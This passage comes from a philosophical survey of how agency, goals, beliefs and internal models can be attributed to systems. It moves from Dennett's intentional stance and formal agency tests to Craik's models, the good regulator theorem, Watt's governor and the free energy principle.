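The strategy works for people nearly all the time, and for most mammals well enough that we can use it to design traps. Dennett extends it to clams, which he describes as staying shut until they are convinced that the danger has passed, and even to lightning. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but can be tricked into taking the second best. The electrician used this idea to protect a water pump.

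Dennett does not try to separate the real believers on this list from the things we merely find it handy to treat as believers. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that we can detect it only by adopting the strategy and seeing how well it works. His view takes something from each of two others. Some people think having a belief is like having a virus, a plain fact about someone's insides, while others think it is more like having style, which depends on what interests the person judging.

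### The lectern

This definition seems to apply to everything. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in the room where he is speaking. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The lectern stays put, as a rational agent with that belief and desire would.

He answers that we learn nothing from the stance in this case that we didn't already know. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we chose its belief and desire to fit. In chess, the stance does help us predict what the player will do. Most positions allow many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good. Someone who has never met the player can rule out the rest by assuming that the player wants to win, and nobody had to adjust that assumption to fit the move.

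The rolling rock is more like the lectern than the chess player. If it wanted to get as low as possible and knew the way, it would carry on over the next ridge to the deeper valley, but it stops in the hollow. We could add that it doesn't know about the valley or that it gives up easily, but only because we had seen where it stopped.

### What the Martians miss

How much we gain from the intentional stance depends on what we could have predicted without it. Robert Nozick turned this into an objection. Suppose Martians could predict everything we do from the motions of particles, as easily as an engineer predicts a thermostat. They would gain nothing from the stance. It seems to follow that we have beliefs from our own point of view but not from theirs.

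Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and correctly predict each movement of his fingers on the telephone and each vibration of his vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see that these movements are interchangeable, they have missed a real pattern.

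He also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, telling someone to drive carefully and pick up a bottle of wine before bringing the boss to dinner. The human predicts that within an hour a car will pull up with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian predicts the same, but only by calculating the car's whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance.

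Dennett concludes that we are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is not up to us. This is convincing about the stockbroker, because it is a fact about the market that a different gesture would have had the same result. It is less convincing about the lectern. Dennett excluded the lectern because the stance doesn't help us predict what it will do, but the stance doesn't help the Martians predict what we will do either. He needs a measure of how much the stance helps that doesn't depend on who is predicting.

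### Shorter than a list

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett takes such a measure from information theory. He prints ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white across each row to form five black bars. He then adds different amounts of random error to the picture. Sending the picture dot by dot always takes 900 bits. If there are few errors, sending the rule and a list of exceptions takes fewer bits.

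Suppose nine dots are wrong. Giving the position of one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so the exceptions take about 90 bits, and the rule adds a little more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list of their positions would take about 2,250 bits, more than the 900 needed to send every dot. A more efficient code could still specify them in about 730 bits, plus the rule. Once half the dots are wrong, the bars don't help, because each dot is as likely to break the rule as to follow it.

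On Dennett's test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone can find it. Its reality therefore does not depend on who is making the predictions. Creatures with other senses might immediately see a real pattern that no human would ever notice. By the same test, the lectern's stillness is a real pattern, because "it stays where it is" replaces a record of its position at every moment, but adding a belief about the centre of the civilised world only makes the description longer.

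Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. Each cell of a grid is on or off. At each step, a cell becomes or stays on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and is otherwise off. Anyone can predict the whole grid perfectly by applying this rule. Shapes also appear that are easier to follow than single cells, such as the five-cell *glider*, which moves diagonally.

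In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of gliders and other shapes in Conway's Game of Life. A self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take up about ten trillion cells. Someone who guessed that it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction could be wrong, since the program may play badly or a stray glider may break the machine. But nothing in the Game of Life is hidden, so people using either method can agree on the state of every cell.

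As Dennett reads him, Richard Rorty held that such patterns exist only for the people who see them. Dennett answers that astrologers see patterns too, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, never by betting on them.

An observer can choose between two patterns when both fit the data about equally well, but choosing a pattern doesn't make it fit any better. Dennett imagines Brown and Jones, who both predict what Ella will do from what they take her to believe and want. Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can attribute his error to noise, as Brown did after wrongly predicting that she would order the steak. Over the years, their predictions might be equally successful. Dennett thinks there would then be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

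### Many ways of getting food

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but thinks the word "stance" makes the matter sound too optional. Chemical explanations are deeper and more precise than explanations by belief and desire, so we need a reason to use the second kind. If the only reason is that we don't yet know the chemistry, talk of beliefs is a stopgap.

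Bennett finds a better reason in what he calls the *unity condition*. An animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. One link between a stimulus and a movement covers everything it does, so we have no reason to say that it wants food. Another animal might get food by running, swimming, climbing or killing, in response to various smells and sounds. These episodes share no stimulus or movement, but in each one the animal could do something to get food, and did it. We may explain its behaviour by a desire for food because we can't describe what unites the behaviour without mentioning food.

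The rock does not meet this condition. It can reach the hollow from many starting points and by many routes, but gravity and the push of the ground explain them all in the same way. A rabbit that goes round a rock, squeezes through a hedge and digs under a fence to reach the same clover is a much better candidate for meeting it.

Bennett also allows that an animal can be wrong about where its food is. Suppose a predator snaps at flies and sometimes swallows a piece of bark of the same size. It might be after flies and sometimes make mistakes, or it might be after anything small and dark, in which case swallowing bark is not a mistake. Bennett suggests looking at what else it does. If it has other ways of catching flies and otherwise ignores bark, it is after flies.

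This partly answers *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), which concludes that nobody can measure objectively whether a thing has a goal. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze to some cheese. Does it want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese later? One can always describe the goal more precisely, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell which description is right. But experimenters can settle several of these questions by changing the cheese or feeding the mouse first. Some will remain open, and Bennett accepts that what an animal wants may be indeterminate. That doesn't make "reaching the opposite wall" an equally good description of the mouse's goal.

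Bennett saw another gap in his own account. If an animal's ways of getting food have nothing in common except that they get food, it is unclear why its running and climbing should lead us to expect that it will dig. Something has to connect them, and Bennett names two possibilities. Evolution may have kept the mechanisms because each fed the animal's ancestors, or the animal may learn which movements bring food. In either case, the prediction relies on something about the animal beyond the behaviour we have seen.

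The condition also needs a limit on what counts as one mechanism. Using Putnam's method, we could join all the animal's chemical pathways with "or" and call the result a single mechanism. The test from *Real Patterns* supplies the limit, because joining the pathways with "or" doesn't make their description any shorter.

### Alike outside, different inside

Someone who takes the intentional stance describes the ball machine and the balance in the same way, as wanting to name the larger city and having the same beliefs about the cues. A realist will say that this description leaves out what matters most, which is how each of them works inside.

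Dennett shows that one pattern can have different causes by describing two ways of printing the bars. The first prints sharp-edged bars and then adds errors. The second scatters black dots thickly around five centres and more thinly further out. It then repeatedly places a narrow window, three dots high, at random on the picture and gives all three dots the majority colour. Sharp edges gradually appear without anyone drawing them. A close observer can tell the two apart, because the second method more often leaves an edge at the ninth or eleventh dot where the first leaves it at the tenth. Dennett thinks it can be sensible to describe both pictures as bars even when we know which method made them.

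According to Dennett, Jerry Fodor holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks some version of this may well be true. But he insists that claiming there is a pattern in behaviour is different from claiming there is a matching one in the brain, and that excellent evidence for the first claim is not yet evidence for the second.

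He is right to separate them. Good predictions may be enough to show that someone wants to name the larger city, but not that she uses the take-the-best heuristic, because that is a claim about the steps she follows to reach her answer.

Some realists go further and say that a thing's internal workings determine whether it is an agent at all. The usual example is Ned Block's imagined machine that finds all its replies in a table. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that if we infer agency only from behaviour, we end up defining agency as behaviour, and a good mimic will count as an agent. They sort systems by how they process information. Some respond only to the present input. Others have a memory but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule. In a third group, the system's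 own activity changes the rule itself. Kagan, Earp and colleagues argue that only systems in this third group could be agents.

Saying when a rule has changed is harder than it looks. Suppose an animal responds more and more strongly to a sound as it gains experience. We can say that its rule has changed, or that it has one fixed rule that takes into account a stored number for the strength of the response. Kagan and colleagues could answer that in a brain the strength of a connection and the activity passing through it are physically different. That seems fair, but it relies on knowing which parts do what, and the mathematical classification alone does not provide that knowledge.

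A more modest position treats success in prediction as evidence. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if explaining a system as an agent is useful, or even indispensable, this is at least good evidence that it is one. Evidence can be outweighed, so someone who holds this view can change their mind after examining the system's internal workings, which they would have no reason to do if they thought that being a believer simply *is* being predictable when treated as an agent.

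### The odds that it is an agent

Several researchers have tried to make the intentional stance precise. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that an observed trajectory comes from an agent. It calls a system a *device* if we describe it by how it responds to each input, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. A thrown stone is easier to describe as a device, because saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

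Let *A* be the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, and *D* their probability if it is a device. If both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

*A* is a weighted average over the goals the system might have. For each goal, the researchers calculate how probable the actions would be for an agent that usually makes a best move towards it and sometimes makes some other move. They weight each probability by how plausible the goal was to begin with, then add them up. They calculate *D* similarly from possible rules of response.

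They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent they considered had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The devices chose each move based on what was directly ahead and the direction of their last move, which gives 24 possible situations.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored "device" over "agent" by more than 250 million to one. They also favored "device" when the triangle turned at each wall. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored "agent" by about 940 to one. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, they favored "agent" by about 98,000 to one. The route was inefficient, but that balloon was hard to reach, and no simple rule of response would have led there. A hundred random moves fit neither description, and "device" was slightly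 favored, with a probability of 0.92.

These probabilities are for a particular observer, as Orseau and colleagues say. An observer who initially thought agents were a thousand times rarer than devices would be almost undecided after seeing the straight run to the magenta balloon.

The observer's list of possible explanations can matter even more than these starting odds. In another test, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards the green one. For these same moves, the figures favour "device" by about a trillion to one if the observer assumes that agents never change their goal, but favour "agent" by about 700 trillion to one if the observer allows that agents occasionally do.

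An observer with unlimited computing time could describe any agent as a device by writing down a general planning program and adding the goal. The planning program has a fixed length, so calling the thing an agent never shortens the description by more than that length, however complicated its behaviour becomes. This is close to a mathematical version of Nozick's objection. To widen the difference, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising descriptions that take a long time to run, which means measuring agency relative to an observer whose computing time is scarce.

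They also point out that a system can invite the intentional stance while only reacting. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network is a very long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. When the formula favours "agent", it means that describing the system by a goal is shorter, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal.

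### A goal for every process

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask more broadly which goals and beliefs an observer could attribute to a system without contradiction, given everything it would do in response to any series of inputs. They represent an attribution as an imagined environment with a signal for success. This environment stands for what the system supposedly believes, so it need not resemble the real one. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

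Every system passes this test. If nothing else, we can attribute to it a goal that it is equally likely to reach whatever it does. If a system never acts at random, we can even find an attribution that makes its behaviour the *only* best one. We say that the system believes any other behaviour would leave it no chance of success. Dennett's lectern and the rolling rock would both qualify.

McGregor and colleagues say this challenges any test that identifies agents by behaviour alone, including Orseau and colleagues' test. That test avoids the difficulty by considering only four goals, or by giving complicated goals very little weight, so its verdicts depend on a judgment about which goals are simple. McGregor and colleagues offer no ranking of their own. They call this a crucial gap in their framework, since they doubt that the "all hope is lost" attribution would ever be useful.

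Their framework does cover how attributed beliefs can change, with the odd result that the beliefs we attribute to an agent depend partly on what it wants. Suppose an agent needs to succeed only once. Its first attempt succeeds nine times out of ten and takes it to room X. Otherwise it ends up in room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing A would bring a second success in X, and pressing B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should press B, because in X it has nothing left to gain. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its behaviour could conclude that it was sure of being in Y, although the chance of that was only one in ten.

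The framework also can't distinguish the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits from the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. Both are true in the same circumstances, so they lead to the same best actions. A person might hold the first without having thought of the second, and would probably take longer to answer a question about the second. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining such delays and errors would require an account of how the system processes information, which a process model tries to give.

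### Relative to a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) generalize from difficulties like these. They start from a common definition, in which an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach that goal. They argue that checking any of these conditions first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. They call the set of four choices a *reference frame*.

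When someone feels their way with a stick, we can draw the agent's boundary around the person alone or include the stick. Whether a thing is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put into our causal model. Any behaviour fits some goal, and a rock's behaviour fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A creature that always does the same thing in the same situation is adapting if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in its habits does.

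Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of a perspective, and so not an objective feature of a system. But agency could be relative and still objective, as motion is. A train passenger is at rest relative to the seat and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both are objective facts.

But physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and can use them to work out what stays the same in every frame. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames and a proof of their claim to future work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is more than their examples show. There may be two sensible places to draw the boundary of a person with a stick, but drawing it around only the stick and the person's left ear would not be sensible. They mention that one could select frames by how well those frames predict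 and explain, which would lead back to Dennett's view.

### Better than a random walk

Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose to measure intelligence by how much better than chance a system searches. They first describe a *problem space*: the states the system could be in, the moves it could make and their costs, the moves that are impossible, how good each state is, and how far ahead the system looks. Then they compare the average cost of reaching a goal by random moves with the average cost to the system itself:

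*K* = log₁₀(random cost / actual cost).

A *K* of 0 means that the system does no better than chance, and each further point means that it does ten times better.

One of their examples is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which follows a chemical trail to food. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in roughly 100 seconds. An amoeba wandering at random would need 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, so *K* is about 2.2 or 2.3.

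Their other example is a flatworm in a solution of barium chloride, which usually destroys its head within three days. By day 37, the worm has grown a new head that tolerates the chemical, and the activity of about 2,700 of its gene transcripts has changed. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires the right combination of ten of these. There are about 5.6 × 10²⁷ combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm takes 3.2 million seconds, which gives a *K* of about 21.

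The second figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If the right combination involved five genes instead of ten, *K* would be about 8.6. If it involved ten, but one combination in every million worked, a random search would succeed a million times sooner and *K* would be about 15. The worm would have done the same thing in each case. Chis-Ciure and Levin accept that observers define the problem spaces, and see it as a merit of *K* that researchers must state such choices openly to use it.

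The rolling rock shows how much can depend on them. Suppose it reaches a hollow 100 metres away in ten seconds. By the rough formula used for the amoeba, something taking a random one-metre step each second would need about 10,000 seconds to get there. That gives the rock a *K* of 3, higher than the amoeba's.

Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that the random searcher must face the same constraints as the system. Gravity and the slope allow the rock only one path, so a "random" rock would take it too, and *K* would be 0. But chemistry may allow the amoeba hardly any more paths, given its state and surroundings. To give the amoeba a high *K* and the rock a *K* of 0, we have to count the amoeba's chemistry as its way of searching and gravity as a constraint on the rock.

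There are good reasons to do so. If an experimenter blocked the receptors that detect the chemical, the amoeba should still be able to crawl but no longer head for the food. The rock has no part that an experimenter could disable so that it still rolled just as freely but no longer downhill. This difference doesn't depend on how anyone defines the problem space, but finding it requires intervening on the amoeba's parts as well as timing its journey.

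## What it takes to contain a model of the environment

An amoeba following a chemical trail responds to the chemical that is touching it. Engineers, by contrast, can work out whether a bridge will carry a train before anyone builds it. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that people can think ahead like this because their brains contain working models of the world.

An *internal model* is a part of a system whose states stand in for states of the environment and guide what the system does. Researchers disagree about how much "standing in for" requires, and on the loosest reading even a doorstop would count as having a model of the door.

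### Small-scale models

Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, divides prediction into three steps. The thinker translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into a claim about the world. Craik thought some machines do the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, adds together oscillations of different frequencies, and the total rises and falls as the tide does at a particular place. Although the machine looks nothing like the sea, Craik calls it a model because it has a similar *relation-structure* to the tide. By this he means only that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time.

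He proposed that patterns of activity in the nervous system imitate outside events in this way. An animal with a small-scale model of its surroundings and its possible actions in its head could use it to try out several actions, choose the best and react to a danger before it arrived. Similarly, shipbuilders tested a model of the *Queen Mary* in a tank because it was cheaper than experimenting with full-sized liners.

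Craik expected every model to break down somewhere, because a model is a different thing from what it imitates. Artificial intelligence researchers also accept that their "world models" will be imperfect. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) requires only that a model capture the properties that matter for its purpose.

Craik also looked for models in inorganic nature and found hardly any. His closest example was the first trickle of water from a mountain spring, which runs to the sea and smooths a channel for the larger flow behind it. A rolling rock could similarly leave a groove for the next one. But neither the water nor the rock has anything like sense organs or nerves, and neither can try out a route before taking it.

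### Every good regulator

Craik offered his idea as a hypothesis. Nearly thirty years later, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* to have proved that a brain must form models of its environment to keep its owner alive efficiently.

Their theorem concerns a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. The system might be the weather, the regulator a heating controller, and the outcome the temperature of a room. They measure the variation in the outcome by its *entropy*, which is zero if the outcome is always the same and increases as the outcomes become more evenly spread. The best regulators are those that make the outcome's entropy as low as possible.

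Suppose that on cold days a controller sometimes chooses a setting that leads to 20 degrees and sometimes one that leads to 18. If 70 per cent of all outcomes are 20 degrees and the rest are 18, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Choosing the first setting more often, so that the split becomes 80 to 20, lowers it to 0.72 bits. This kind of improvement is possible whenever two responses to the same weather lead to different outcomes, so the best controllers never respond in this way. They may still alternate between two settings that both lead to 20 degrees. Conant and Ashby drop one of the two, which does not change the outcomes and leaves a controller whose setting depends only on the weather. They call this function from weather to settings a model of the weather.

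Conant and Ashby's proof shows less than their paper's title suggests. They say that some equally successful regulators are not models, only "unnecessarily complex", like the controller that alternates between equivalent settings. Their definition of a model also includes functions that give the same answer every time. In a cellar that stays at 12 degrees in all weathers, the best controller does nothing, yet it counts as a model of the weather. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *General agents contain world models* before proving their own theorem.

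A regulator can also achieve low entropy without succeeding. Alfred Harwood's forum post *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* repeats an example of a thermostat that almost always brings a room to 350 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of a hot oven. The thermostat counts as a good regulator because the temperature hardly varies.

In the discussion below the post, Richard Kennaway objects that the theorem doesn't cover ordinary thermostats, because they measure the temperature of the room and not the weather that disturbs it. Others reply that one can divide time into short steps and apply the theorem to each. Conant and Ashby knew the difference between responding to an error and responding to its cause. A cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat if its blood cools, but usually its skin detects cold air first, and the cow warms itself before its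 blood cools. They thought the theorem covered both methods but preferred the second, because a regulator that responds only to errors can never prevent them completely.

Even when the theorem applies, the "model" is just a rule for responding to each kind of weather. It does not predict tomorrow's weather or how another setting would have affected the room, so it is much less than Craik had in mind.

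### Reading beliefs into a heater

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a result that covers every good regulator by changing the meaning of "model". Under their definition, a regulator has a model if an observer could attribute to it beliefs about the environment that would change sensibly as new information came in.

For example, suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree per step when a heater is on and falls by one degree per step when it is off. A sensor reads the temperature after each change. The heater switches on at 19 degrees, switches off at 21, and stays as it is at 20.

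We first choose a *good set*, the combined states of heater and room that we count as success. Here, these are the states where the room temperature is from 19 to 21 degrees. For an animal, the good set might depend on body temperature instead.

Being in the good set now does not guarantee staying there. If the heater is off at 19 degrees, the next temperature is 18. We therefore look for a *regulating set*, a non-empty part of the good set that the heater and the room never leave once they are in it. There is one with four states:

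(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

Virgo and colleagues call a system a good regulator if it has such a set.

The *belief map* then assigns a belief to each state of the heater by listing the temperatures that occur with it in the regulating set. "On" occurs with 19 and 20, so we read it as the belief that the temperature is 19 or 20. We read "off" as the belief that it is 20 or 21.

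These beliefs have to change consistently. Suppose the heater is on, so that it "believes" the temperature is 19 or 20. After one step of heating, the temperature must be 20 or 21. If the sensor reads 21, the heater switches off and its belief becomes "20 or 21", which includes the right answer. If the sensor reads 20, the heater stays on and its belief is again "19 or 20", although a person in its place would now know that the temperature was exactly 20. The heater loses this information because its two states cannot distinguish three temperatures. Virgo and colleagues allow beliefs to become vaguer in this way, as if the agent had forgotten something it no longer needed, but a belief may never exclude a possibility that is still open.

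The theorem states that a system is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute to it beliefs that change in this way and always imply that its goal is satisfied. A regulating set is closed, so it contains every situation that could follow from any situation in it. The beliefs are lists of the situations in that set, so they never leave out anything that could happen next. The same reasoning works in reverse. The heater meets the condition because both of its beliefs lie within the range from 19 to 21.

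The observer still has a lot of freedom in interpreting the heater's states. Suppose the heater also stays on below 19 degrees, and its owner is content with anything from 15 to 21. We can then add "on" at 15, 16, 17 and 18 to the regulating set, and the set remains closed. "On" now means "from 15 to 20 degrees", although nothing in the heater has changed. But we could not read "on" as "exactly 19", because one step later the heater would still be on and the temperature would be 20.

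Virgo and colleagues think the beliefs belong as much to the observer as to the system, and they connect this view with Dennett's intentional stance. An observer has to choose where the system ends, what it is trying to do, and how it is supposed to be doing it. They mention possible ways to remove these choices, such as defining an organism's good set as all the states in which it still exists, but leave them for later work.

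### Doorstops and detectives

The theorem applies even to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so it can have only one belief, which is that the situation is in the regulating set. It never has to revise this belief, because the situation never leaves that set. The rock in its hollow is like the doorstop if we decide that its goal is to stay there.

At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues describe a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects until one is left. The beliefs we attribute to the detective change with each discovery and affect where the detective goes next. Virgo and colleagues call the doorstop's model trivial and the detective's non-trivial. The heater's model is almost as simple as the doorstop's. Its beliefs only rule out 21 degrees in the "on" state and 19 degrees in the "off" state.

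This explains how the theorem can be true even though researchers have built many simple robots and simulated creatures that do well without any apparent model. Such systems have a model in this sense, but it may be trivial. The drawback is that saying a system has a model then adds little to saying that it regulates. Virgo and colleagues have no measure of how trivial a model is, and unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that designing a regulator has to begin with building a model.

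Attributed beliefs can also be false. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) attribute beliefs with probabilities to systems. One example is a machine that receives two kinds of signal, say heads and tails, and stores only how many more heads than tails it has received. We can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins someone is tossing. Suppose one coin lands heads two times in three and the other one time in three. Each head then doubles the odds on the first coin and each tail halves them, so if the odds began even, three extra heads make them 8 to 1. If we instead suppose that the coins land heads three times in four and one time in four, three extra heads make the odds 27 to 1. Both interpretations are consistent with how the machine works. If the signals actually came from cars turning left or right at a junction, the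 attributed beliefs about coins would still be consistent but false.

### Watt's governor

James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines at a steady speed, became the standard test case for whether a regulator needs to represent anything. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each of which carries a metal ball. As the spindle speeds up, the balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the steam valve. As it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens. At a steady speed, the angle *θ* between each arm and the spindle satisfies

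cos *θ* = *g* / (*lω*²),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of the arm and *ω* is the speed of rotation. Arms half a metre long settle at about 44 degrees when the spindle makes 50 turns a minute, at 60 degrees when it makes 60, and at 69 degrees when it makes 70.

The philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor in "What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?" (1995) to argue that intelligent systems might not need representations. An engineer could have built a device that measured the speed, compared it with a target, calculated a correction and adjusted the valve, but Watt's governor doesn't follow these steps. Van Gelder denied that the angle of the arms represents the speed, since two things can vary together without one representing the other. He added that the angle matches the speed only when the engine has settled, because the arms take time to catch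 up after a sudden change in load. He thought it better to describe the arms and the engine as continuously influencing each other.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. The delay is a weak objection, since a thermometer also takes time to respond. The angle differs from things that merely vary with the speed, such as the temperature of the engine's bearings, which may rise as the engine runs faster but does not affect the valve. If someone held the arms out at 69 degrees while the engine was running normally, the valve would partly close and the engine would slow down, as if it had been running too fast.

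Covariation is therefore not enough, and Bechtel is right that how a system uses it matters. But if someone disconnected the spindle from the engine, the arms would drop and the valve would open fully, however fast the engine was running. The governor registers the speed only while the engine is driving it, and it cannot try out a change in the valve before making it. The arms are an internal model of the engine's speed on the loose definition, but not in Craik's sense.

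In "Predictions in the eye of the beholder" (2020), Manuel Baltieri, Christopher Buckley and Jelle Bruineberg wrote equations in which the Watt governor has a model of the steam engine and acts to reduce the errors in its predictions. They suggested that such models are descriptions for an observer, not evidence that the governor itself makes predictions, and that a theory that fits almost any system may not explain much about cognition.

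### Whose model is it?

The equations came from work on the *free energy principle*, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It starts from the premise that an organism stays within a limited range of states while exchanging signals with its surroundings. Under certain assumptions, one can describe the organism's inner states as encoding beliefs about the outside world. *Free energy* is, roughly, a measure of how badly those beliefs account for the signals that reach the organism. While the organism persists, its free energy stays low, so the organism looks as if it were constantly correcting its beliefs or acting to make them true.

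Stones also persist, and some researchers apply the mathematics to them. This could mean that even a stone has something like a model of its surroundings, or that the mathematics doesn't show which things have one.

The philosopher Thomas van Es (2021) takes the second view in *Tools for Thought*, arguing that writers on free energy use "model" for two different things. One is the model scientists make when they study a system, by listing variables and the statistical relations between them. The other is a model that the system itself would use to make predictions, and its existence needs a separate argument. Fodor's planets illustrate the difference, because they fit Kepler's laws without using them.

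Van Es defends *instrumentalism*, the view that the mathematics is a tool for scientists and does not describe anything the organism uses. The opposing view, *predictive processing*, holds that the brain contains a model of the causes of its signals and uses it to predict those signals. Evidence for this has to come from studying brains and behaviour. The timing of the dragonfly's head movements is one example, and nobody has found comparable evidence in a stone.

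In a chapter, van Es and Michael Kirchhoff ask what separates pebbles from organisms. They consider the idea that an organism is a network of processes that sustain one another, and that the network will break down if those processes stop. The free energy mathematics can describe how such a network distinguishes itself from its surroundings, but it leaves out the constant risk of breaking down, so it misses part of what makes an organism different from a pebble.

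Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, point out another limitation of the original free energy literature, where a system's model comes from the actual dynamics of its environment and so can't differ from that environment. A stone with such a model cannot be mistaken about what kind of world it is in. Biehl and Virgo's own framework lets an observer choose the attributed model independently, so the model may be wrong. But this gives the observer even more freedom, to the point that a machine with no outputs can count as believing that its actions affect the world.

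According to Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, a system models its environment only if it organises the information it stores about it and uses that information in later interactions. This excludes a stone that merely warms in the sun, but the minimum is so low that a system of four electrons might qualify. They also describe more demanding levels, at which a system responds to its own past patterns or constructs possible futures and uses them to guide its actions. Craik's small-scale models belong at the highest level.

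Van Es is right that a system doesn't contain a model just because we can write down a model of it, but it doesn't follow that no organism contains one. To tell whether an organism does, we need criteria that a stone could fail to meet.

### Stricter conditions

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), the philosopher William Ramsey argues that anyone who calls an inner state a representation has to explain what makes it work as one. It is not enough that the state responds reliably to one thing and causes another. When someone pulls a gun's trigger, the firing pin moves and sets off the cartridge, but we can explain this fully without saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey thinks that much of what scientists call representation in the brain is like the firing pin. By this standard, the arms of Watt's governor are like the firing pin too.

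He finds maps more promising, because they work by resembling what they stand for. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski develop this idea in a 2017 paper on structural representations. This work yields four conditions, and a traveller's street map meets all of them. The lines on the map are arranged like the streets. The traveller acts on the map. The traveller can also use it at home, when the streets are out of sight. Finally, the map can be wrong, in which case the traveller gets lost.

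A much simpler system can meet them too. Robert Cummins and Ramsey both discuss vehicles that steer by a groove cut in the shape of the track. As the vehicle moves forward, a peg slides along the groove and turns the wheels. The bends in the groove come in the same order as the bends in the track, and the vehicle needs no sensors. If a bend in the groove is in the wrong place, the vehicle runs off the track.

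Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the resemblance itself helps to cause the success. We can test this by gradually distorting the groove. If they are right, the vehicle should stay on the track less and less well.

Such a test matters because resemblance is easy to find. If we can pair things however we like, the stones in a wall can "resemble" the streets of a city, for much the same reason that Putnam's rock can run any program. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea therefore requires that the system use the relations. The order of the bends in the groove affects how the vehicle steers, but nothing uses the relations we picked out between the stones. But he also accepts a mere correlation as representation if a system uses it to achieve results that evolution or learning has favoured, so not everyone would insist on all four conditions.

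The heater does badly on them. If someone covers its sensor so that the reading stays at 20, it stays on or off, whichever it was, and the room gets steadily hotter or colder. A heater on a timer does better. Suppose it has no sensor and alternates between two steps on and two steps off. If it starts at 19 degrees, the temperature goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19, just as before. The timer has four positions, and each occurs at exactly one temperature, so the belief map gives it more precise beliefs than it gives the heater with a sensor. Its positions follow the same cycle as the temperature, control the heating, and keep cycling when the room changes in some other way. If someone opens a window and the room cools by an extra three degrees, the timer will be three degrees out from then on.

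Most people would hesitate to say that a timer represents the temperature of a room. In a chapter of *Tools for Thought*, van Es and Erik Myin raise the same kind of objection to the four conditions as defenders of predictive processing use them. They give an example that satisfies all four but intuitively does not count as a representation.

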